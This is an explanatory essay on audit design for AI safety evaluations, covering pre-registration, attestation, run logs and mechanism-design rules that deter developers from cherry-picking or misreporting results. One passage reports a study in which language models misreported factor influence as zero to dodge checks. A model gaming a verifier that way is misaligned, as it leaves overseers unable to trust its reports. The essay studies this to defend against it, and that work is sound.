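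The exemption should apply only when the risk is absent. A text model can't produce a fake recording of someone's voice, so it can be exempt from a test of audio watermarks. Another of the institute's indicators covers whether a developer prevents *fine-tuning*, further training by users, from disabling a model's safeguards. A developer that lets anyone download its model may be unable to do this, but the risk is still present. The developer should get a low mark on that component even if it says the indicator doesn't apply, because a buyer needs to know that users can remove the safeguards. It can earn credit elsewhere for any benefits of openness.

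## Making the record of tests complete and checkable

A strict rule for missing results makes it costly for Developer A to leave out its 14, as long as that test is on the scorer's list. The rule does nothing about results the scorer doesn't know to expect, such as the other nine runs of a test that A ran ten times. To catch those, the scorer needs a complete record of A's testing, which takes five steps:

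1. The scorer fixes the list of tests, and the developer names the exact model version it will test.
2. The developer registers a dated plan before the first run. The plan states the settings, the safeguards, the number of runs and how the developer will calculate each result. This is *pre-registration*.
3. The developer logs every run, including those that crash or that it abandons.
4. The developer reports all the results and explains any departure from the plan.
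5. Outsiders compare the report with the plan and the log.

| Step | What it prevents or exposes | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the tests and the version | Skipping weak tests; releasing a different model from the one tested | Choose favourable settings; repeat a test until it goes well |
| Register the plan | Changing the settings, the number of runs or the calculation after seeing results | Try everything in private first and register what worked |
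| Log every run | Presenting the best of ten logged runs as the only one | Run the test outside the log |
| Report all the results | Leaving out the 14 | Misstate a result |
| Let outsiders compare | Reporting anything that contradicts the plan or the log | Keep runs out of the log |

The log is of little use without the plan, because nobody could tell whether the developer had planned all ten logged runs or had kept rerunning the test to get a good score.

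### What registration changed in medicine

A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must report all the drug's mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's complete record of these trials with what appeared in medical journals.

*Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* gives the results of an early comparison covering 74 trials of older antidepressants. The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones looked positive. Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared as if they had succeeded.

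Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, but only seven of the 15 negative ones. This was still an improvement, since by the same researchers' count only 11% of the older negative trials had been reported accurately. Journals exaggerated the average effect of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

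The trials in the 2022 study suggest that registration helped get negative trials published. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a number in a public registry, and all eight were published in journals, although two were published with significant results that the FDA had not found. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. But five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so its makers' habits may explain the pattern just as well as registration does.

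A 2007 US law required many clinical trials to be registered. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. The share of trials in the public registry rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results posted there rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials stayed unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, one of six did, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

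Compliance is much weaker where no law applies. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials that still had no results in the US registry more than 13 months after they ended, and the law required results for only four of them.

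Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers registered none of these trials before publication, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when they registered all of them, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

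This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, such as a shortage of promising new heart drugs. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received funding before the registry opened in 2000. Their researchers registered them before publication, but not necessarily before the trials began.

Registration also doesn't stop people from quietly departing from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period of 2015. It compared the outcomes reported in each article with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry, and accepted any change that the article declared. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

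Goldacre and colleagues could discover this only because the plans were public, and checking each trial took them between one and seven hours. They sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. A safety scorer that relies on registered plans should therefore set aside time to check results against them and publish the discrepancies itself.

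The results in a trial's official registry entry may differ from those in its journal article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the two in 74% of the late-stage trials they examined.

### Why AI developers can rehearse

A developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon on its own machines, so it can find out in private what works, register that, and then follow its plan exactly. A drug company can't easily run ten trials in secret and register the best, because a trial can take years and involve hundreds of patients.

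Requiring a fresh run after registration removes most of the gain from best-of-N selection. If a developer ran the same test ten times under the same settings, the best run's lead was mostly luck and won't carry over to the registered run. A developer can still gain by choosing the most favorable setting. If a refusal test gives results between 79 and 91 because its five settings really differ, the developer can register the setting that gave 91 and expect about 91 again, unless the scorer prescribes the settings or asks for all five results.

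A fresh run also gives no protection if the developer can reproduce a lucky result. Testers can often set a *random seed*, a number that determines the model's random choices, and the same seed may then produce the same answers. A developer that picks its own seed can try a hundred beforehand and register the one that gives the best score. The scorer should instead pick the seed at random after the developer has registered.

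Deadlines for registering tests also have to be stricter than in medicine. US law allows a trial to be registered up to 21 days after the first patient joins it, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. This does little harm when the results are years away, but an AI developer given the same 21 days could finish its tests, look at the results and then write the plan.

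The FDA gets complete files because a company can't sell its drug in the United States without submitting them. AI scorers have no such power. A private scorer can at most require a complete log for a ranking and penalize gaps.

### Reporting standards made for AI

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists much of what a good plan or log would contain. A report that follows it includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the result, and the results under other test conditions. It also states what findings would have contradicted the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered them in advance. A developer that has to report the number of runs and representative statistics for them can't present the best of ten runs as if it were the only one without lying.

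If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent third party can review them and contribute a statement to the report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a thorough report on a poor test can satisfy it. It also applies to the tests that the report includes, and its summary checklist has no question about which other tests the developer ran.

*Audit Cards*, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, these include limits on the evaluators, such as their computing power and access to data, and arrangements for independent review, such as audit trails. This information helps a scorer judge how much an outside test adds. For example, an outside tester with only two days and no access to the raw answers would be very unlikely to notice a missing run.

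*Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles 101,955 published test results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checks whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

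Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. The researchers could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold they had set. Some of these differences may come from matching errors, because the researchers' software recognised only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a check. Others may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. No entry had a link to a pre-registered plan, but this is weak evidence about whether developers write such plans, because the researchers have not yet connected the collection to a registration system.

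The researchers also scored how fully each benchmark was documented, using a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%. A benchmark's score depends largely on whether another project automatically generated a summary card for it from public sources, which can't have made the benchmark itself more rigorous. Among the benchmarks on which someone had tested GPT-5, those with such a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

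The researchers give no grades or pass marks for completeness because they want to discourage *safetywashing*, their term for passing off complete documentation as good evaluation. They acknowledge that they can't fully prevent it. A scorer can require completeness before accepting a result, but awarding points for it would let a developer offset a bad result by filling in a form.

### Proving that a reported result is genuine

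All these documents still depend on the developer's word. *Attestation* is cryptographic or hardware-backed proof that a stated model got a stated result on a stated test. Hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can contribute to it.

The simplest method is a *hash commitment*. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find two files that share a string or work back from the string to the file. A developer can publish the hash of its model weights or test plan before testing, then later show the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check whether the file has changed. If the file is short enough to guess, the developer should add random characters before hashing it, or outsiders could try likely versions until one matched.

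A commitment proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that the developer ran the test. A developer could also publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited it. The scorer should therefore accept only one plan per model version and list every commitment publicly.

A *zero-knowledge proof* also covers the result. The developer commits to its weights and runs the model on the test. It then translates the whole calculation into equations and produces a proof that they hold for the committed weights and the reported result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The obstacle is the computing power needed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" and uses secure hardware instead.

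They run the test in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a measurement of the image together with this key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
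3. The enclave calculates the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. It then runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

Users can later talk to the model through another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the tested model's. This check would expose a developer that tested one version and served another.

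Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost by running 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon's enclaves.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

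A *token* is a piece of text about the length of a short word. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares ordinary cores with a GPU. $5.80 is still a small sum, and time was the bigger problem, because the enclave would need about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens and the GPU about 8 minutes.

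The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers used a compressed version. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to compression and to a difference in how much text the two set-ups could handle. Their protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a similar gap appeared on a test of dangerous capabilities, the compressed model's score would make the original look safer than it is.

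Newer hardware removes some of these limits. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU use. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found protected operation practical on a single GPU for two models, the larger nearly four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The protection slowed responses noticeably, and the study recommends measuring the slowdown for each model instead of assuming a fixed figure. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for several linked GPUs as a limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the connections between GPUs.

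Everyone still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. The parties can run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which proof to believe. But this puts the model and the questions on more chips, and an attacker who compromises any one chip can leak both.

### Recording the runs that nobody reports

None of these techniques proves that a developer has reported every test run. A developer can run a test ten times in an enclave, get ten valid proofs, and submit only the one with the highest score. That proof is genuine and covers the right model, but on a 100-question test the score is still about 6 points too high.

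The public log in Schnabl and colleagues' design helps a little, because the enclave itself sends the result there. Each entry in such a log can include the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry later would break the chain. But whoever operates the machine could disconnect it before it sends a bad result, and Schnabl and colleagues' analysis explicitly excludes attacks that block communication. A developer can also rehearse the test on an ordinary computer, which leaves no entry in the log.

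A better log records each attempt before its result is known. The scorer could issue a numbered ticket and a random seed for every run, and the enclave would not start without a ticket. If the developer has used tickets 1 to 10 and reports only the result for ticket 7, everyone can see that nine results are missing. The scorer should treat an unfinished run like any other missing result, since otherwise a developer could stop any test that was going badly. It can allow a repeat after a real technical failure, provided that both attempts stay in the log.

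The alternative is for someone else to run the tests and record every attempt, as the trading platform Minerva does when it searches for strategies. By default, it searches in 20 rounds of 50 candidates each. Because many of these 1,000 candidates are nearly identical, Santoni and colleagues estimate a smaller effective number of independent attempts. A safety scorer that corrects for repeated attempts would need a similar adjustment, since ten slightly different versions of one model offer fewer chances of a lucky result than ten unrelated models.

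The operator's log also has to be public, or at least available to the scorer. Chatbot Arena's operators had the votes on every private variant, but developers could keep those results out of the ranking.

### Keeping the questions secret and up to date

Even with tickets and an outside operator, a developer can practise on a public test as often as it likes and ask for a ticket once it is satisfied. The questions may also get into a model's training data by accident. Scorers can prevent both by holding back some or all of the questions until the official run.

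This is hard for models that run only on the developer's servers, because those servers receive every question the tester asks. The scorer then has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions, like the statement Anthropic published on its website about storing testers' content. Running the test in an enclave could replace that promise with a technical barrier, with the drawbacks described above.

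Secret test questions also become less secret each time they are used. Suppose the scorer has 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each official run. After ten runs, a developer that keeps the questions it receives will have about 65% of them. If nine developers take three runs each, together they will have seen about 94%.

Developers can also work out a test's answers from scores alone. If they submit answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and get an exact score back each time, they can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions they know every correct answer. Rounding the scores and limiting submissions both make this harder. But even with a limit of two, a developer that reports only the better score gains an average of 2.3 points from luck on a 100-question test. If the scorer publishes the average of all submissions for a model version,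 another attempt no longer raises the expected score, and the limit is needed only to keep the answers secret.

Replacing used questions takes a lot of work when experts have to agree on the answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health, where even clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He had organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking to get usable answers. Five interviews can't establish how much work a typical benchmark takes, but they suggest that a scorer can't simply order new questions for every release.

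Questions go out of date even when nobody has leaked them. Li and colleagues point to hate speech, whose wording and targets change over time, so a fixed set of examples gradually stops measuring what it was meant to measure. They also note that the field has no established rules for revising or retiring benchmarks, and nothing like the notices programmers get when software becomes obsolete. A scorer should give each set of questions a version number and an expiry date, and mark scores from different versions as not directly comparable.

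If the scorer holds questions back, readers can't judge whether they are any good. The scorer can publish a few examples at the start, along with a hash of the full set, and release all the questions when it retires them. Readers can then use the hash to check that these are the questions the developers faced, and look for wrong answers or topics that favoured one developer.

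## Deciding which reports to verify and what a false one costs

A log exposes a false report only if somebody compares the two. Few scorers have the resources to do this for every result, so they need an *audit rule* that sets which reports they verify, how often, and what happens if one is false.

Suppose Developer A's ten results average 64, but A reports an average of 84.2 and states that this covers every test it ran. In the earlier example, A reached 84.2 by leaving out its five worst results, but said nothing false because it didn't claim that the report was complete. Here A does make that claim, and a scorer can use the log to show that it is false. Scorers should therefore require a statement of completeness with every report.

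If a detected false claim scores zero and the chance of detection is q, A scores an average of (1 − q) × 84.2 by lying. An honest report scores 64, which is better than lying when q is above 1 − 64/84.2, or 24%. If detection only restores the score to 64, lying scores an average of (1 − q) × 84.2 + q × 64. That is more than 64 unless q is 100%, because A still gets the honest score when it is caught.

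In general, a developer with true score t that claims r, and ends up with p if caught, does better by being honest when

q > (r − t)/(r − p)

The table gives the chance of detection needed to deter a claim of 84.2.

| Developer's true score | Caught: zero | Caught: zero now and in the next edition | Caught: zero and a further loss worth 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 64 | 24% | 14% | 11% |
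| 30 | 64% | 47% | 29% |
| 14 | 83% | 71% | 38% |

Giving a score of zero for a false report deters weak developers least, because they have the least to lose. Exclusion from the next edition has the same drawback. A fixed loss, such as a forfeited deposit, deters them better.

These figures also assume that each point is worth the same to the developer. If a buyer accepts only models that score at least 80, A's honest 64 earns it no more than a zero would. A then has a reason to lie if there is any chance it won't be caught, unless getting caught would lose it more than this sale. If getting caught would also lose A other sales worth four times as much, the chance of detection needed to deter the lie falls to 20%.

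### Checking a few components at random

The scorer could check two of A's ten components, picked at random after A has submitted its report. If f of the ten are false, the chance that both checks miss them is (10 − f)/10 × (9 − f)/9. With five false components, this is 5/10 × 4/9 = 22%, so the scorer has a 78% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the scorer has a 20% chance of catching it.

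| False components | Two checks | Three checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 5 | 78% | 92% | over 99% |

Whether a 20% chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. Suppose A lies about only one test, reporting 100 instead of 14, which raises its average from 64 to 72.6. If one false component reduces the whole score to zero, a 12% chance of detection deters the lie, so two checks are enough. If the scorer sets only the false component to zero, A still gets 100 on that test four times out of five, which is far better than reporting 14. Deterring the lie would then require an 86% chance of detection.

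Random checks are too weak for a component that can trigger a cap. In the earlier example, raising the security score from 29.9 to 30 raised an agent's total from 30 to 89.8. To deter a developer from lying about that tenth of a point, the chance of being caught and scored zero would have to be at least 67%. The scorer should verify such components every time and use random checks for the rest. To verify them, it also needs the raw record, because rerunning the test can't distinguish 29.9 from 30.

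### Checking only the winning claim

Economists study the trade-off between checking reports and risking lies as part of *mechanism design*, the theory of how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and have their own interests. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) credits Townsend's 1979 work on debt contracts with starting the study of costly verification. A lender who can't see a borrower's profits can demand a fixed repayment and inspect the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, since a borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying.

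Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, apply the idea to several candidates who compete for one prize when nobody can pay or fine anyone. Their best rule works as follows:

1. The organiser names a favourite and a threshold in advance.
2. Every candidate reports its value, and the organiser subtracts the cost of checking that candidate.
3. If nobody except the favourite is above the threshold, the favourite wins without a check.
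4. Otherwise the organiser checks only the highest claim. That candidate wins if the claim is true, and someone else wins if it is false.

A lie can't win the prize, because the favourite's own report makes no difference under step 3 and the organiser checks any claim that would win under step 4. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is essentially a random choice among the best rules of this kind. They assume that a check always reveals the truth and costs the candidate nothing, and that the organiser knows how likely each value is.

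This rule suits a buyer choosing one AI model from a shortlist, or a scorer giving an award to the safest one. It doesn't suit a full ranking, where a developer can gain by lying to move from seventh place to fourth. Another problem is that, in the model, a candidate is more likely to be the favourite if it is expensive to check, so a scorer who copied the rule would favour developers that are hard to inspect.

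### Evidence that some developers cannot produce

In 1986, Green and Laffont considered agents whose true situation limits what they can claim. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) expresses this limit by giving each false report a cost of either zero or infinity. A developer whose model scored 14 can write "80" in a document at zero cost, but if attestation works, it can't produce a valid proof of an 80 and can only withhold the proof of its 14.

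A scorer can save money by sorting evidence this way before planning checks. Attested results need few checks for falsehood, but the scorer still has to look for missing ones. Most of the budget can then go to statements that any developer could write, such as the claim that a report is complete.

If the scorer can't check everything a developer claims, it also has to choose which part to check, a problem Glazer and Rubinstein studied in 2004. For example, suppose a model takes two tests, with independent results that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The scorer wants to approve the model if its average is at least 50 but can check only one result. If it always checks the same test and approves models that score at least 50, it makes the wrong decision in 25% of cases. If it lets the developer choose the test and approves models that score at least 66.7, it is wrong in only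 16.7% of cases, because it can infer from the developer's choice that the other result is no better.

However, this rule has a serious fault for safety, because a model with 67 on one test and 0 on the other would pass. If both results must be acceptable, the developer shouldn't choose which one the scorer checks.

### Whether to announce the rule in advance

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) asked whether someone who pays people based on their evidence does better by fixing the payments beforehand. In their example, a dean wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and another quarter have evidence that they are worth 30. If the dean doesn't announce salaries in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the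 dean pays everyone who shows no evidence 50, the average worth of that group.

To make professors reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay them more for revealing it than for staying silent. Professors worth 30 would then earn more than those worth 60, which would make his salaries less accurate. He therefore gains nothing by announcing a policy. Hart and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever everyone wants the highest reward, people can hide evidence but not forge it, and they slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when doing so doesn't lower their reward.

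The dean's 50 corresponds to the fair default value for a missing result. A scorer who only wants accurate scores can't improve on it by committing to a different value. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) points out that this research takes the available evidence as given. An AI developer decides which tests to run, so a scorer who also wants developers to run more tests can still gain by committing to a low value for missing results.

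Commitment matters much more when checking costs money. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) explains that its optimal rule requires costly checks even though nobody lies under it, so the checks never find a lie. Once the reports are in, the scorer is tempted to trust them and save the money, and developers that foresee this will lie. The scorer should therefore publish the number of checks and the penalty before developers report, set the money aside, and choose which components to check by a public random draw.

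### How little checking is enough

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out the least checking that makes people report their own competence truthfully. Their example is a home exam that students mark themselves, after which the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retake. They impose three conditions:

- Telling the truth is each student's best choice, whatever the others do.
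- A truthful student never gets less than the true score.
- No grade can fall below a fixed minimum, −ξ. If ξ is zero, the worst penalty is a grade of zero.

Within these limits, the teacher wants to check few students and also keep grades close to true scores. The rule that Meir and colleagues propose has a cutoff γ. Anyone who reports γ or less gets γ without a check. The teacher checks anyone who reports a higher score r with probability

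(r − γ)/(r + ξ)

A student whose report is true, or whom nobody checks, gets r. A student caught lying gets −ξ. If the probability of a check is q, a liar gets (1 − q)r − qξ on average, or r − q(r + ξ). Substituting the formula for q reduces this to γ, whatever the false report was. Every student can get at least γ honestly, so no student gains by lying. If γ is 64 and the worst grade is zero, a report of 84.2 has a 24% chance of being checked, as in the deterrence calculation.

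| Reported score | γ = 64, worst grade 0 | γ = 50, worst grade 0 | γ = 50, worst grade −100 | γ = 0, worst grade 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9% | 29% | 12% | 100% |
| 84.2 | 24% | 41% | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 36% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule that meets their conditions, some cutoff does at least as well on both the number of checks and the inflation of grades, however the true scores are distributed. If some students truly deserve zero and the worst grade is also zero, avoiding all inflation requires checking every student.

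The proof assumes perfect checks, but it doesn't require the teacher to know how the true scores are distributed. That knowledge only helps in choosing γ. For instance, if the scorer knew that no developer was below 60, a cutoff of 60 would inflate nobody's score. Meir and colleagues calculate from the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, that checking 20% of students would keep the average inflation below 5%, but they did not try the rule on real students.

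A teacher who doesn't know the distribution can set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports. This adds at most 1/n to the average inflation, where n is the number of students. In a school of 1,000, that is at most 0.1 points out of 100, but for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index it could be up to 11 points.

The bigger problem for a safety score is the cutoff. With γ at 50, a model that deserves 14 gets 50, which hides the weakness a buyer needs to know about. Printing "50 or less" doesn't solve the problem. If readers take that to mean about 25, they treat an honest developer at the bottom as a 25, while a developer that lies still gets 50 on average. The scorer would have to set γ at 25 and check more often, or find a heavier penalty.

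### When reporting more means getting checked more

Under this rule, higher claims are more likely to be checked, and honesty is still the best strategy. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a setting where such a link leads to silence. They study language models that must report how much each part of a question, or *factor*, influenced their answer. A verifier tests a factor by changing it three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and that count.

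If the verifier chooses which factors to check without regard to the model's report, the model scores best by reporting truthfully. Zhang and colleagues prove this for checks that may be noisy but are right on average. A verifier with a limited budget might instead check factors in proportion to their reported importance, but this rewards the model for reporting every factor as unimportant, because then nothing is checked and it loses no points. An honest model does lose points. For a factor that changes the answer half the time, a report of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points per check, because three trials can never give exactly one half.

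Zhang and colleagues used measured influences from 4,000 cases to simulate an agent that always picks the most profitable report. Under proportional checking, the agent falsely reported that 36.9% of the factors had zero influence. Paying a bonus for each factor reported and checked led it instead to exaggerate factors that had no influence. When the verifier reserved 10% of the budget for checks that didn't depend on the report, about 98% of the simulated reports were truthful.

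That 98% comes from the simulation. The proof for mixed checking compares the truth only with complete silence, and the share of the budget it requires depends on how noisy the checks are. If a question has two factors that each change the answer half the time, the proof's formula gives a minimum of 25% with three trials per factor and 9% with ten, so 10% isn't a safe figure to copy.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five real language models. When given the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always chose silence under proportional checking and the truth under independent checking. When they had to work out the incentives from a description of the rule, they chose the truth much less often. A company with a legal department may work out the incentives better than the models did.

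The two papers reach different results because they treat an unchecked report differently. In the home exam, a student who avoids a check by reporting a low score gets a low grade, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' game, a factor that nobody checks carries no penalty. A safety scorer can therefore check high claims more often, as long as it penalizes missing results heavily. It should not concentrate its checks on whichever developers publish the most. A company with a 200-page system card would then face dozens of checks, each of which may turn up an honest mistake, while a company that publishes three numbers would face almost none. Besides penalizing missing results, the scorer should reserve some checks for every developer and every component, whatever the reports contain.

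### When to ask for another test

A true result can go out of date, especially if the developer keeps changing its model. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies when a decision-maker should ask for a new one. Its main example is the American waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients have priority. Transplant centres must update each patient's test results at fixed intervals, ranging from a week to a year depending on severity, and may also send updates in between. Earlier research cited in the paper found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority, but waited until the deadline to report changes that lowered it.

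The model has two periods, and the decision comes at the end of the second. The agent always wants approval, while the decision-maker wants to approve only if the true state at that time justifies it. The state usually carries over from the first period to the second but sometimes changes. The agent can run a test in either period and can hide the result but not forge it.

If the decision-maker ignored the agent's interests and the cost of testing was moderate, it would ask for a second-period test only when the agent had reported nothing in the first. An agent can exploit this by secretly testing early and reporting the result only if it is good, which gets it approval without having to test again.

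The remedy is for the decision-maker to ask for a new test after a good result or no report, but not after a bad result. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that this policy is best whenever that trick would be worthwhile and both sides' testing costs are intermediate. If the trick isn't worthwhile and the decision-maker's testing costs are high enough, the decision-maker does better to accept the early good result. The proof assumes that the decision-maker sticks to its announced policy and that neither side pays the other.

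If an AI developer volunteers a good result in March, the scorer should ask for a new one before publishing the score in June. The scorer doesn't need to ask for a retest when a developer volunteers a bad result, but it should let the developer submit a better one after fixing the model. Asking only developers with good results to retest may look unfair, so the scorer should announce the policy before anyone submits.

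### When an honest developer fails the check

Most of these rules assume that a check never contradicts an honest report, but rerunning a test can. On the 100-question test described earlier, a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If the scorer treats a rerun more than 5 points below the reported result as proof of a lie, it will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 19% of the time. A tolerance of 10 points lowers the rate to about 4% for each test checked.

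A wide tolerance makes exaggeration harder to catch. If A reports every result 5 points too high, a rerun with a 10-point tolerance catches each false result only about 19% of the time. Comparing averages works better, because if the scorer reruns all ten tests, the difference between two honest averages has a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. A 5-point tolerance on the average then wrongly flags an honest developer about 0.3% of the time and catches A's exaggeration about half the time.

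Meir and colleagues also give a rule for noisy checks that never has to decide whether someone lied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scorer checks a report r with probability r. Without a check, the developer gets r + 1/4. With a check, it gets 2s − 3/4, where s is the result of the rerun. For a developer with true score t, the average grade works out as

1/4 + 2rt − r²

which is highest when r equals t. A would get 66.0 points out of 100 on average by reporting its true 64, and 61.9 by claiming 84.2.

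Under this rule, developers do best by reporting honestly, however noisy the rerun is, as long as it is right on average. But the scorer has to check half of all developers if their true scores are spread evenly, and the rule inflates the best and worst scores by up to 25 points. An honest developer's grade also depends on whether it is checked and on noise in the rerun, and can be as low as −75. When grades can't fall below zero, Meir and colleagues suspect that nothing beats a random choice between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks, but they haven't proved it. Few buyers would accept a published safety score that worked like this.

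Separating the correction from the penalty seems more practical. If a rerun scores lower than the developer reported, the scorer publishes the average of the two results and asks for the raw log. It imposes the heavy penalty only if the log contradicts the report, for example if it shows nine other runs that the developer said it hadn't made. Logs can also contain honest mistakes, so a developer should be able to correct its report without penalty until the scorer announces which components it will check.

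### When penalties are weak or developers refuse

A private scorer can lower a developer's score, publish what it found and exclude the developer from later editions, but it can't fine a company that never agreed to be fined. If developers want the score badly enough, the scorer can also make them sign an agreement that includes a deposit. Publishing the finding may be the strongest of these penalties because customers and courts can react to it, but the scorer can't predict how much that will hurt the developer. The verifier's willingness to make such a finding depends on who pays it.

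Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied how to award a prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner at random from the shortlist. With few candidates, the highest claim wins, but the organiser limits how high and how low claims can go. Both rules give up some precision so that candidates gain less by lying. A safety scorer with weak penalties could similarly publish a few broad grades instead of scores to one decimal place. Developers would then gain nothing from a small lie that leaves them in the same grade, but more from one that lifts them into a higher grade, so the scorer should concentrate its checks on reports just above each boundary.

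Developers may also refuse a check once they know which component the scorer has picked. Suppose A falsely claims 84.2 but can withdraw its report and take a default score of 50 when it learns of the check. If the chance of a check is 24%, lying would earn A 76 points on average, and the scorer would have to raise that chance to 59% to deter it. Refusing a check after submitting a report should therefore carry the same penalty as a false claim.

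Some developers may decline to take part. Ben-Porath and colleagues can ignore this because in their model staying out is never better than taking part and losing. An honest AI developer may be better off staying out, particularly if it fears a wrongful accusation. With two checks and a 4% error rate for each, a developer with a true score of 84 would lose more than 6 points on average if every failed rerun reduced its score to zero. Requiring proof from the log before any penalty therefore also makes it easier to recruit honest developers.

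*Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) shows that everyone will accept the best rule if the parties can store information and commit to releasing it if somebody refuses. The threat works without anyone having to carry it out. A scorer could similarly discourage developers from refusing to take part by announcing that it will run its own tests on any released model whose developer declines and publish the results next to everyone else's. It can't inspect that developer's logs, so it would count the components that depend on them as missing.

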